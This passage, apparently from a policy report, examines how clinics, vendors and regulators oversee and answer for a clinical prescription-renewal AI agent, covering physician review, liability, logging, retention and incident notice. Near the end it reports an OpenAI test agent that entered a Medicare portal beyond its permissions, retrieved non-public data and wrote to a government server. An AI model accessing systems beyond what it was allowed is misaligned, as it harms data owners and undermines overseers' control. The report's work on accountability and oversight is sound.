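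Training and awareness may not be enough to ensure that physicians catch an AI's errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a course on judging AI output, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. A hospital could run a course, and a vendor could put a notice about automation bias on the approval screen, but neither would then know whether the physician would catch a 20 mg order.

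For most high-risk systems, the EU AI Act's logging rules do not require a record of who checked an output or how well they checked it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified each result. A hospital that planted errors and measured how many its reviewers caught would have much better evidence of effective oversight than the Act requires.

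### A trial to compare approval with sampling

None of these studies compares approving every action with reviewing a sample for the same amount of clinician time. Suppose an agent drafts 200 renewals a day. A physician who spends ten seconds on each needs about 33 minutes. In the same time, she could examine 20 of them at random for 100 seconds each. If she catches half of the errors when approving quickly, as in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, and 90% when reviewing carefully, then sampling catches only 9% of all errors, because it covers a tenth of the renewals.

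On these assumptions, individual approval catches many more errors than sampling. The detection rate for quick approvals would have to fall below 9% before the sample caught more. Automatic dose limits don't change this, since a clinic can combine them with either method. Sampling compares better when errors repeat. If a software fault doubles the dose in 20 of the 200 renewals, the sample will probably include two of them, and a physician with 100 seconds per order is more likely to work out the cause and have the vendor fix it. A physician who approves each order individually might refuse ten of the faulty ones without noticing the pattern.

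A trial could settle this by randomly assigning clinics to one method or the other, then switching them after a few months. All the clinics would use the same agent with the same automatic limits, and clinicians would have the same amount of review time in both periods. Researchers would plant both isolated errors and repeated faults, at a rate low enough to resemble normal work. The gateway would stop every planted order before it reached a pharmacy. Once a reviewer had identified the cause of a repeated fault, the researchers would simulate the vendor's repair.

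The main result should be the share of errors caught before the patient would have taken the first dose, with dangerous errors counted separately. The researchers should also count the errors caught later, the correct orders refused and the hours patients waited. The trial has to run for months, because a physician's attention may change between the first week and the time she has seen several thousand correct renewals.

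## Who should answer to the regulator: the vendor, the care provider or both

However a clinic reviews its agent's orders, some wrong ones will reach patients, and a regulator may then ask for an explanation. Some think the clinic should answer, because it chose the agent, decided what the agent could do and owes the patient a duty of care. Others would hold the vendor responsible, because only the vendor can see and change how the agent works. A third view is that each should answer for what it controls.

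Most of the public debate is about lawsuits. In a malpractice case, a court decides who compensates the patient, while a regulator can demand records, impose a fine or suspend a license even if the patient never sues. The arguments about knowledge and control apply to both courts and regulators, but a regulator can question only the people and companies under its legal authority.

### The care provider chose the tool

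Alaap Shah, a health lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, argues in PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026) that hospitals cannot transfer responsibility for AI to their vendors. He points out that older laws on privacy, discrimination, contracts and professional duties already apply to AI without mentioning it. A hospital that waits for an AI statute therefore faces legal risk in the meantime. Medical Economics (2025) lists validating a tool, training staff, arranging consent and auditing among a hospital's own duties.

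The argument for holding the clinic responsible is that it can learn things the vendor may not know. The vendor of the lisinopril agent may not know that the clinic's medication lists are out of date, or that one physician approves 200 renewals a day. The clinic can find out both, and it can switch the agent off. Holding the clinic responsible also gives the patient and the regulator one obvious place to start.

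This is roughly the present position in most US states, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group that develops guidance on medical AI. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes his answer when asked who is responsible when something goes bad: "Right now it's the health system." Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control agents and answer for them, and was not recommending the present position.

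Vendors often take the same position in their contracts. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a wrongful death case in Alabama, Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems, over software that screened patients for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors.

A physician writing for KevinMD (2026), who used to give independent medical opinions under a Texas statute, objects that such terms make clinicians liable as reviewers without giving them what a real review requires: the records, enough time to compare them and the authority to decide. A disclaimer can even leave the clinician worse off, because she has agreed in writing that the judgment was hers alone. The objection is good if the vendor's screen showed the physician only "renewal approved", but weaker if it showed the dose and the current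 prescription side by side.

### The vendor controls how the agent works

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants vendors to bear much more of the responsibility. Bettelheim and Owens report that in November 2026 it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The product's makers and vendors would be liable instead, along with any hospital or insurer that required physicians to use it. The AMA also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

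The AMA's main argument doesn't depend on its interest in protecting physicians, who would otherwise pay. An AI system can make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check which data it used. The American Hospital Association made a related point in letters to federal agencies in late 2025. It asked for standards under which vendors would monitor their tools after sale, because hospitals often cannot see faults inside them.

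Some vendors accept that they should be accountable. Digital Diagnostics, whose AI detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images, welcomed earlier AMA policy that held developers accountable and expected those selling autonomous systems to manage liability. Accepting this is easier for a company whose product makes one diagnosis from one kind of photograph. A renewal agent depends on the clinic's medication lists, ordering interface and settings, and its vendor may be reluctant to answer for all of them.

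The phrase "as intended" also leaves much open to dispute. If the screen showed 20 mg and the physician approved it without noticing the dose, the vendor would say that she had not used the agent as intended, because its instructions told her to check the dose. She could reply that the vendor intended it for busy people and knew how they behave.

### Each answers for what it controls

The AMA's own issue brief on liability, published about two weeks before that call, is closer to the third view. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the brief gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy the tools. In it, the AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the development and deployment is outside their control. The AMA presented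 the framework as a way to protect patients while supporting responsible innovation.

Under the AMA's test, responsibility falls on the party best positioned to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that this will often be the developer, the software vendor, the implementer or the buyer. The test works well when one party clearly had the better chance to prevent the harm, but less well for the lisinopril order, which the vendor could have prevented by testing its software and the clinic by comparing each order with the current prescription.

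Contracts complicate any such division. Under an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets the clauses that vendors use. Care providers also ask vendors for indemnities. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* notes that vendors may resist broad ones, especially where they use the data to improve models for other clients. An indemnity shifts only the financial loss, so if HHS fines the clinic, the vendor may have to reimburse it, but the clinic still has to answer HHS's questions.

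Anderson told Newsweek that Utah was considering shared liability, and pointed to Doctronic's malpractice insurance as a sign of change. The policy makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, but insurance, too, gives regulators no new power over Doctronic.

Patients have less reason to care which company is held responsible, as long as one is. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, has argued that people harmed by AI should not have to prove what went wrong inside the system to claim compensation. The EU's new product liability directive partly meets this demand. It covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

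### Whom American regulators can reach

No single US regulator covers the whole lisinopril case.

| Regulator | Whom it can question | What it could ask about the 20 mg order |
|---|---|---|
| HHS, under HIPAA | The clinic, the pharmacy and the vendor | Whether each protected the patient's data |
| FDA | The vendor, if the agent is a medical device | How the vendor designed and tested the agent |
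| State medical board | The physician | Whether she prescribed with proper care |
| State pharmacy board | The pharmacy and its pharmacists | Whether they dispensed the order properly |

HIPAA binds the clinic directly, and parts of it also bind the vendor as a business associate. HHS can penalize the vendor for breaking the Security Rule or misusing patient data. The vendor may also make promises that exist only in its contract with the clinic, such as giving a week's notice of every update. If the vendor breaks one of those, the clinic can sue or end the contract, but HHS cannot impose a penalty.

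The clinic can also be liable for the vendor's HIPAA violations if the vendor is its "agent" in the older legal sense of a person or company, not software, that works under its control. A clinic that directs the vendor's daily work in detail may therefore take on more of the vendor's legal risk than one that only buys a service. HIPAA covers the privacy and security of information, so a wrong dose is usually not a HIPAA violation.

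The FDA could ask much better questions, but only if the agent is a medical device. Federal law doesn't count some decision-support software as a device. To be excluded, the software must support a health professional's decisions using ordinary medical information, without analyzing images or signals such as heart tracings. It must also let her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

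In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance that applies this exclusion more generously. Its 2022 guidance generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

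An agent that proposes lisinopril 10 mg, displays the current prescription and waits for the physician could well fall outside device regulation on this basis. An agent that sends the order by itself fits the exclusion badly, because no professional reviews the order first. Its vendor might still argue that repeating an existing prescription is administrative work, which the law also excludes. The guidance addresses software that makes recommendations and does not settle how to treat software that acts on its own.

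If the agent is a device, the vendor must assess whether a significant change needs FDA clearance and must generally report deaths and serious injuries within 30 days. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, but physicians' offices do not. Device status can also help the vendor. Medical Economics describes a 2024 Louisiana case, Dickson v. Dexcom, about whether a manufacturer could use one type of FDA authorization to block patients' injury claims. The case didn't involve AI, but many AI devices receive the same type of authorization.

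Many clinical tools fall outside the FDA's authority. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations 2026* (2026) describes the remaining federal powers, held by the Federal Trade Commission and the HHS civil rights office, as too limited to make up for this. This is the main practical weakness of making the vendor answer to the regulator. If an agent isn't a device, there may be no health regulator with the authority to ask how it works. In October the AMA called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI, and the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but a framework for devices would not by itself cover tools that aren't devices.

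State medical boards have the opposite limitation, because they can suspend the physician's license but the vendor has none. Under a resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March, the association would draft model laws to stop AI "providers" from getting independent licenses. Such laws would limit prescribing to people whom a board can discipline, but the board would still have no power to discipline the vendor.

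### The AI Act's two roles

The EU AI Act makes both the vendor and the care provider answerable for high-risk systems. The vendor must manage risks, test the system, document it and correct faults after sale. The care provider must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and make sure any input data it controls are relevant. If the care provider has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities.

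Dennstädt and colleagues call the vendor's and the care provider's duties distinct but overlapping. Whichever party breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones, which matters because many vendors of clinical agents are startups. Like the logging duties, these duties do not apply yet, and how they will apply to medical devices is uncertain.

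Under Article 25, a care provider takes on the vendor's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital would do this if it bought an agent to book appointments and then had it decide which emergency patients to see first.

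The original vendor then stops being responsible for that system under the Act. It must still cooperate and provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

A modification is substantial only if the vendor's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. If the vendor built and assessed a switch that turns approval off, a clinic that uses the switch still counts as a care provider. If the clinic's own programmer writes a script that presses "approve" on the physician's behalf, the clinic has probably made a substantial modification and may take on manufacturer's duties that it is not equipped to meet.

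### The end of AI model cards

It is hard to hold a clinic responsible for its choice of tool if it had little information when it chose. A federal rule has provided some of that information. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, developers of certified EHR software have had to show users 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. These include who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, its performance in testing and how the developer would maintain it. The law firm Covington notes that the agency called this the AI model card requirement. Developers also had to follow risk-management practices for the same tools.

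HTI-5, the federal rule that nearly removed the tamper-resistance criterion, ends both requirements around the turn of the year. Pennic confirms that ONC kept this part of its proposal in the final rule. The EHR Association (2026), whose members had to produce the model cards, said it was pleased that the agency had adopted a number of its recommendations, but its statement did not mention the cards.

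The cards would have been of limited use in the lisinopril case. They covered tools that a developer supplied as part of certified software, so a separate vendor's agent did not need one. Even if the EHR's maker had supplied the agent, the card would have described the tool in general, not what it did at 10:05. A card would have been more useful earlier, when the clinic could have asked whether anyone had tested the agent on doses.

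A clinic must now get those answers through its contract. Physicians Practice (2026) calls the vendor contract one of the most important risk documents a practice will sign, and finds that many practices sign without knowing what happens if the AI contributes to an error. A two-physician clinic often lacks a large hospital system's power to insist on seeing test results, so removing the cards makes it less fair to hold the clinic solely responsible for what it bought.

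### If a vendor update changed the dose

Suppose the vendor installs a new version of the AI agent overnight. It shows the physician a dose of 10 mg but fills in the order with the first strength in the clinic's drug catalog, which is 20 mg. She approves 10 mg, but the pharmacy receives an order for 20 mg.

If only the clinic answers to the regulator, the regulator will ask why it used an untested version with patients. That is a fair question if the vendor gave notice of the update and a way to test it. If the vendor changed the software without telling anyone, the clinic's only mistake may have been signing a contract that allowed this. The clinic could try to recover its losses from the vendor, but the regulator's finding would still be against the clinic.

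Holding the vendor responsible makes more sense, provided someone can show that the update caused the error. The log has to record which version ran at 10:05, and someone has to run the previous version on the same request to see whether it orders 10 mg. Probably only the vendor still has a working copy of that version.

If each party answers for what it controls, the vendor answers for the update and the clinic for its response. Suppose a pharmacist phones the clinic at 11:00 about another patient's doubled dose, and the clinic leaves the agent running until 4:00. The clinic should then answer for the orders sent after it had a reasonable chance to act on the call. Its share of responsibility for the day's harm therefore depends on the time of the call, which may not appear in either party's agent log.

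Under current US law, the medical board would probably have little basis to act against the physician if a reliable record shows that she approved 10 mg. HHS would have no obvious privacy violation to pursue. The FDA could investigate the vendor if the agent were a device, but the vendor may have kept the physician's approval in the process partly so that the agent would not count as a device. The party at fault might then answer to no health regulator, although the Federal Trade Commission could act if the vendor had advertised the agent deceptively.

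### If a clinic setting removed the approval

Now suppose the vendor changed nothing, but a clinic administrator turned on an option that sends renewals without approval. The agent misreads the medication list and orders 20 mg, and no physician sees the order before it reaches the pharmacy.

How much the clinic and the vendor should each answer for depends on facts that a regulator would have to establish. The clinic seems the natural party to answer because it used the setting to remove the person who might have caught the error, but the vendor built both that setting and the agent that produced the wrong dose.

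| Question | Answer that points to the vendor | Answer that points to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| How did the option come to be on? | It was the default, or an update turned it on | An administrator turned it on |
| What did the instructions recommend? | Automatic release for routine renewals | Approval of every order |
| Was there a dose limit? | The vendor did not offer one | The clinic left it off |
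| Who knew about dose errors? | The vendor knew and gave no warning | The vendor had warned the clinic |

If the vendor's instructions recommended human approval and the clinic's administrator ignored them, the clinic would have breached its duty under the AI Act to follow the instructions. If the vendor instead marketed automatic release as safe for renewals, the clinic followed the instructions, and the regulator should ask the vendor what evidence it had for that claim.

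The medical board would start with the physician because the order went out in her name. If she had agreed to automatic release, the board could ask why she thought it safe, and outside a program such as Utah's it might also ask whether the order was a lawful prescription. If the administrator had turned on the option without telling her, she would have a good defense, but the board has no power over an administrator who holds no medical license.

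The setting that skips approval may also change the vendor's position with the FDA. A vendor that sells it can hardly claim that a professional reviews every recommendation, so the agent is more likely to count as a device. If the clinic had instead bypassed approval with its own script, against the vendor's written terms, the vendor would have a much better argument that it sold only decision support.

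## Why a divided record slows an investigation

Suppose the lisinopril patient faints four days after starting the doubled dose, and the family complains to the state medical board. The board's investigator wants to know whether the error came from the agent, the physician's review or the clinic's ordering interface. The clinic, the vendor and the pharmacy each hold some of the records that could settle this, and a fourth company may hold more, but the board licenses only the physician.

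### Six records and who can demand them

The investigator should be able to find where the error arose by comparing the doses in the agent log, the EHR and the pharmacy record. To find out why it arose, he also needs the version of the model that ran that morning and the standing instructions the vendor sends to the model with every request.

| Record | Who holds it | Who can demand it in the US |
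|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Vendor | FDA, if the agent is a medical device; a court |
| Model version | Vendor, and the model company if the vendor uses another firm's model | FDA, if the agent is a medical device; a court |
| Tool calls, with the dose sent | Vendor | HHS, for questions of privacy and security; FDA, if the agent is a device; a court |
| Approval | Vendor, or the clinic if the physician approved in the EHR | The medical board, if the clinic has it; HHS, for privacy and security; a court |
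| EHR entry | Clinic | The medical board; HHS, for privacy and security; a court |
| Pharmacy order | Pharmacy and prescribing network | The pharmacy board, from the pharmacy; HHS, for privacy and security; a court |

HHS has the widest reach of the agencies. Under 45 CFR 160.310 and 160.314, it can inspect the records of the clinic, the pharmacy and the vendor, and issue subpoenas, but only to find out whether they complied with HIPAA. It could reasonably ask whether someone had altered the agent log, though it would have little basis for asking why the model chose 20 mg.

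Many state boards can also subpoena records from companies they don't license, though they may need a court in another state to enforce a subpoena against a vendor there. A court hearing a lawsuit could order that all six records be produced, but someone has to sue first, and the two sides usually take months to exchange evidence.

Under HIPAA's rules, if another company has sole possession of information that HHS wants and refuses to hand it over, the clinic must certify this and describe its efforts to get the information. The clinic could do this in a letter, but HHS would still not have the log.

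Once the postponed rules apply, Article 21 of the EU AI Act will let a national authority demand a high-risk system's automatic logs directly from the vendor. This removes a step from the investigation, but the vendor only has to provide the logs it controls.

### Matching records without a shared number

The vendor may identify the patient by an account number, the clinic by a medical record number, and the pharmacy by name and date of birth. If the clinic's ordering interface never received the agent's request number, 4417, the investigator has to match the order by drug and time.

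Matching records by time can be unreliable. Suppose the clinic sends 200 renewals in an eight-hour day, and the clocks could disagree by up to four minutes in either direction. The investigator then has to search an eight-minute window, which contains about three other renewals on average. If a tenth of renewals are for lisinopril, including the one under investigation, there is about a 28% chance that at least one of the others is too. The patient's name would identify the right renewal, but someone at the vendor first has to look up the account number for that name.

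American clinics and pharmacies can partly link their records, because the standard format for electronic prescriptions, NCPDP SCRIPT, has a field for the prescriber's order number. The link between the vendor's log and the EHR is more likely to be missing.

The clocks behind a divided record may also disagree. The federal rule quoted in *Auditing actions on health information* (2020) requires a certified EHR to take its times from a clock synchronized by the Network Time Protocol, a standard method for setting computer clocks over a network. But certification doesn't cover a separate vendor's clocks, and a certified product's clock can still drift if clinic staff misconfigure its server.

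An investigator can often measure how far two systems' clocks disagree by comparing their logs. For example, if the clinic's clock is slow and both systems recorded their exchange to a tenth of a second, the investigator can compare the timestamps to estimate how far behind it is.

| Event | Vendor's clock | Clinic's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor sends the order (t₁) | 10:05:00.0 | |
| Clinic receives the order (t₂) | | 10:01:10.2 |
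| Clinic sends a confirmation (t₃) | | 10:01:10.4 |
| Vendor receives the confirmation (t₄) | 10:05:00.6 | |

By the clinic's clock, the order arrived almost a minute before the physician approved it at 10:02, which makes it look as if the agent acted without permission. The Network Time Protocol estimates the difference between two clocks as

θ = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

Here the offset is (−229.8 − 230.2) / 2 = −230 seconds, so the clinic's clock was 3 minutes and 50 seconds behind the vendor's. The messages spent a total of 0.4 seconds in transit, so the estimate can be off by at most 0.2 seconds. After correction, the order arrived at 10:05, three minutes after the approval. The method needs all four times, but many EHR audit entries give only one, sometimes rounded to the minute. It also assumes that nobody has changed the times.

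### Records that expire and models that change

Companies delete their logs on different schedules. Suppose the model company keeps requests for 30 days, the vendor keeps its agent log for six months, and the clinic keeps its EHR log for six years. The complete record then exists for only 30 days. After six months, the clinic's entry for the order remains, but nothing shows what the physician saw on the vendor's screen.

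A company generally has to stop routine deletion once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. The clinic would expect one when the family phones, but the vendor might not until somebody tells it. If the clinic spends two weeks consulting its insurer before telling the vendor, the vendor's software could delete the log without anyone having done anything wrong.

Model updates can be even harder to trace. Model companies sometimes offer a model under a general name that always refers to the newest version. If a vendor logs only that name, the name in its logs will be the same before and after an update, and its engineers may not know the model changed. If the model company has since retired the old version, nobody can test it.

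Even when the old version still runs, repeating the request once proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. If the model gets the dose wrong once in 200 attempts, an investigator who repeats the request 100 times would miss the fault about 61% of the time. The investigator would also need the medication list exactly as the agent retrieved it, since the clinic has probably corrected the list by then.

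### Confidentiality terms and the model company

Vendors often treat their instructions to the model as trade secrets, and a contract may forbid the clinic from showing outsiders the vendor's screens or test results. A 2020 federal rule, 45 CFR 170.403, restricted such terms for developers of certified health software so that users could discuss problems with the software. The rule does not cover an agent vendor whose product is not certified.

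Privacy law can also hold up an informal request. A business associate such as the vendor may disclose patient data only as its contract with the clinic permits or as the law requires. If the board's investigator phones and asks for the log, the vendor may be right to refuse until the clinic agrees or a subpoena arrives. HIPAA requires the contract to give HHS access to the relevant records but doesn't require it to give a medical board access.

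The clinic usually has no contract with the model company. If that company receives identifiable patient data from the vendor, it is a business associate too, and HHS can question it. If the vendor removes the identifying details first, which is good for privacy, HIPAA may not apply to the model company.

The second *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It also concludes that developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects share the responsibility, and that none of them can make an agent reliable alone. It describes managing agent supply chains as a subject of ongoing research. Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act will require the vendor of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply.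 That should help the vendor answer questions, but it doesn't give the clinic its own access.

### Orders that a hospital could not see

A case from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows how long a customer can struggle to see records in software it uses every day. In October 2020, the VA hospital in Spokane, Washington, began using an electronic health record (EHR) system made by Cerner, which Oracle later bought. The VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) found that by June 2021, the software had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders.

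The cause was a drop-down list of locations that doctors had to choose from when ordering a test or an appointment. The list included some locations that the software could not match to that kind of order. If a doctor chose one of those, the software accepted the order without warning but sent it to a list called the unknown queue instead of the department that should have acted on it. A radiology technician reported the problem on the fourth day, after patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled.

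Hospital staff could not open the queue, so a Cerner employee had to send them a daily report of its contents. VA could not produce that report itself until March 2022, more than 16 months after the launch. VA's clinical reviewers made 1,286 assessments and identified 149 cases of harm, two of them major. In one of these, a homeless patient at risk of suicide never got the follow-up appointment his psychiatrist had ordered. He later called a crisis line, and a hospital admitted him.

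Cerner and VA disagreed about what Cerner had told VA about the queue. The inspector general found no evidence of a usable warning before the launch, although Cerner's customers had been discussing the queue on its help forum since at least 2014. After seeing the draft report, Cerner produced a document asserting that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020 and that Cerner staff had recorded the approval in an email. The leader and the leader's supervisor both denied knowing about the queue before the launch, and the VA office in charge of the project could not produce the email when the inspector general asked for it. Two of the four Cerner employees the inspector general questioned replied only after the draft had gone out.

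Direct access to the records was more useful than asking people about them. At a meeting in June 2022, the head of VA's EHR office told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had run their own report that morning and found 522.

The case is limited as evidence about agents because it involved no AI and nobody alleged that anyone had changed a log. The inspector general also did not independently verify VA's data. VA's deputy secretary disputed the count, arguing that the radiology orders, 77% of the total, were not unfilled orders. The deputy secretary also said that most unfilled orders resulted from human error. Still, a clinic could face the same problem if its agent puts failed renewals in a list that only the vendor can open.

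### Vendors' claims about their own products

An investigator who can't inspect a vendor's software may have to rely on a certificate or on the vendor's published test results. Two settlements show why that is risky, though neither ended in a finding against the company.

In 2017, eClinicalWorks, one of the largest US vendors of EHR software, agreed to pay $155 million together with three of its founders and three other employees. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the government alleged that the company had hidden from its certifying body that the software did not meet the requirements. To pass a test of standardized drug codes, the company had allegedly typed the 16 required codes into the software instead of building the ability to look up any code. The government also alleged that the audit log did not accurately record what users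 did and that the software did not reliably record orders for imaging.

The case began when Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, sued under a law that rewards whistleblowers. The settlement resolved the allegations without determining liability. The government did not allege that anyone had edited a log to hide a medical error. If the allegation about the log was right, the entries were wrong from the start, and an investigator who compared them with a vendor's agent log could have blamed the wrong party.

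The second settlement concerned Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarized patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's press release on the settlement (2024). Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the share of summaries with serious invented content) of less than one in 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it also claimed a "critical" rate below 0.001%, the equivalent percentage. The attorney general's investigation found these figures "likely inaccurate".

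A hospital could hardly have checked such a claim itself. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 summaries contain a serious error, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

Pieces paid no penalty. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) reports that the company agreed to disclose how it measures accuracy, warn customers of known or reasonably knowable harms, and accept periodic state monitoring until 2029. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that the agreement concerned only its hallucination rate. The attorney general's announcement did not give a corrected error rate or identify an injured patient. The case is useful mainly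 because it shows that a state can investigate a vendor under ordinary consumer-protection law, even if no health regulator has authority over the product. That power covers what a vendor told its customers, so it would help in the lisinopril case only if the vendor had made a misleading claim about its agent.

### Incidents outside any contract

Sometimes the company that holds the record has no agreement with the care provider. An Ontario hospital faced this problem after an AI note-taker joined a September 2024 meeting about liver patients through a departed physician's calendar. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) identifies the tool as Otter.ai, which the hospital had never approved. The physician had used his personal email address for the meeting invitation, against hospital policy, and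 nobody removed him from the invitation list when he left.

The hospital found out only because the tool emailed its summary to everyone on the list. The hospital asked the physician to have Otter.ai delete the recording, presumably because the account was his, but he did not respond. The hospital reported the breach to the commissioner 85 days after the meeting. In October 2025, 13 months after the meeting, the commissioner's office was still recommending that the hospital send Otter.ai its own formal deletion request. It also told the hospital to change its procedures so that the privacy office contacts such companies directly and immediately.

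The letter relies on the hospital's account and does not include Otter.ai's, so it is evidence that the hospital had not asked the company, but not that the company would have refused. The commissioner also wanted to contain a leak, whereas an investigator of a medical error would first want the company to preserve its copy.

A breach in Australia shows how slow notification can be, although it was not a dispute between a vendor and a care provider. OpenAI was testing an internal agent without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes its dates from emails and texts tabled in parliament.

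| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent got into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff found the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
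| September 19 | The prime minister's office learned of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of past agent runs, so some of the first delay was the time it took to notice. It then took another 29 days to tell the agency. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient-level records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of parliament and described new safety measures.

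Services Australia and OpenAI each had part of the evidence. In its email, OpenAI described the agent creating a small test file on the server and reading it back. According to Brinsa, Services Australia's version was that the agent wrote records to an internal server. These may well describe the same act, but checking would require both OpenAI's record of the run and the server's own log, and server logs from June may no longer exist by September.

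Government agencies, like AI companies, can be slow to report incidents. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of the agency's dealings with the privacy regulator. Services Australia reported 165 data breaches over seven years, 117 of them at least 50 days after becoming aware of them.

### A number and a checkpoint

The cheapest remedy is a correlation identifier that follows the order through every system. Software companies already have a standard for this, the World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context (2020), which defines a 16-byte number that programs pass along with each request. The main cost is engineering, because the vendor, the EHR maker and the prescribing network must each store the number and pass it on. How far it gets depends on the least cooperative of them. A shared number doesn't make the entries true, and the vendor's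 software could still attach 4417 to the wrong order. Sharing the number also makes it easier for anyone who steals two of the logs to link them.

Exchanging checkpoints is even easier, since each is only 32 bytes. The vendor and the clinic could add a count of the day's orders, so they would notice that evening if 200 were sent and 199 received. Checkpoints would have helped little with VA's missing email or the allegedly inaccurate log at eClinicalWorks, because they reveal only later changes to a record. They also don't give the investigator a right to see any records.

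### Access clauses and matched retention

A contract can provide that right. The vendor could promise to give the six records, within ten days of a request, to any authority that regulates the clinic, and to require the same of its model company. Some laws already require similar clauses. Under Medicare law, certain contracts worth $10,000 or more a year between care providers and suppliers must give HHS access to the supplier's books for four years, so that it can verify costs. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks' contracts for critical computing services to give financial regulators rights of access and inspection.

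Vendors would have to pay lawyers and staff to handle requests, and would reasonably want regulators to keep trade secrets confidential. Only the clinic can enforce the clause unless a statute requires it or the contract gives regulators rights of their own. The clinic may not want the board to see the log. A standard clause written by regulators would help small practices, which can rarely negotiate one themselves.

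The parties should also keep their records for the same length of time. Storage would cost little. If each of the clinic's 200 daily renewals involves eight tool calls, and each call takes up 50 kilobytes including the retrieved documents, six years of records would fill about 175 gigabytes. Storing that much costs $3.50 a month at a monthly rate of two cents per gigabyte. Privacy is the larger problem, because the vendor and perhaps the model company would hold copies of patients' charts for years. A clinic could reduce this exposure by having the model company keep only a salted commitment to each request, while the vendor keeps the text and the salt. The model company could then confirm the vendor's copy without holding patient data, but nobody could recover the text if the vendor lost it.

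Matching retention schedules does not help if a party deletes early or goes out of business. The contract should therefore let either side order a hold on deletion by sending a message, without giving a reason, and should specify who receives the logs if the vendor closes.

### Notice of model changes and incidents

The vendor could give two weeks' notice of model changes, log a dated version number for each, and keep the previous version available for testing for at least as long as patients usually take to complain. Urgent fixes for dangerous faults need an exception, with notice the same day. The vendor can keep an old version only if the model company does, and running a large model that few customers use is expensive. Most clinics also can't test every update. The vendor could run each new version on a fixed set of invented patients and log the doses it orders, so that an investigator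 could compare versions even after the old one is gone.

A deadline for reporting incidents needs a starting point, such as discovery. A limit of 72 hours from discovery would have required OpenAI to send notice by August 15, at least 26 days earlier than it did. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, or the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a planned regulator could penalize AI companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) says the new laws are expected from 2027. A clinic's contract should set a deadline in hours, name a person who can receive the notice at any time of day, and cover wrong orders as well as security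 breaches. HIPAA already gives a business associate at most 60 days to tell a clinic about a breach of patient data, but that rule usually doesn't cover an error such as a doubled dose.

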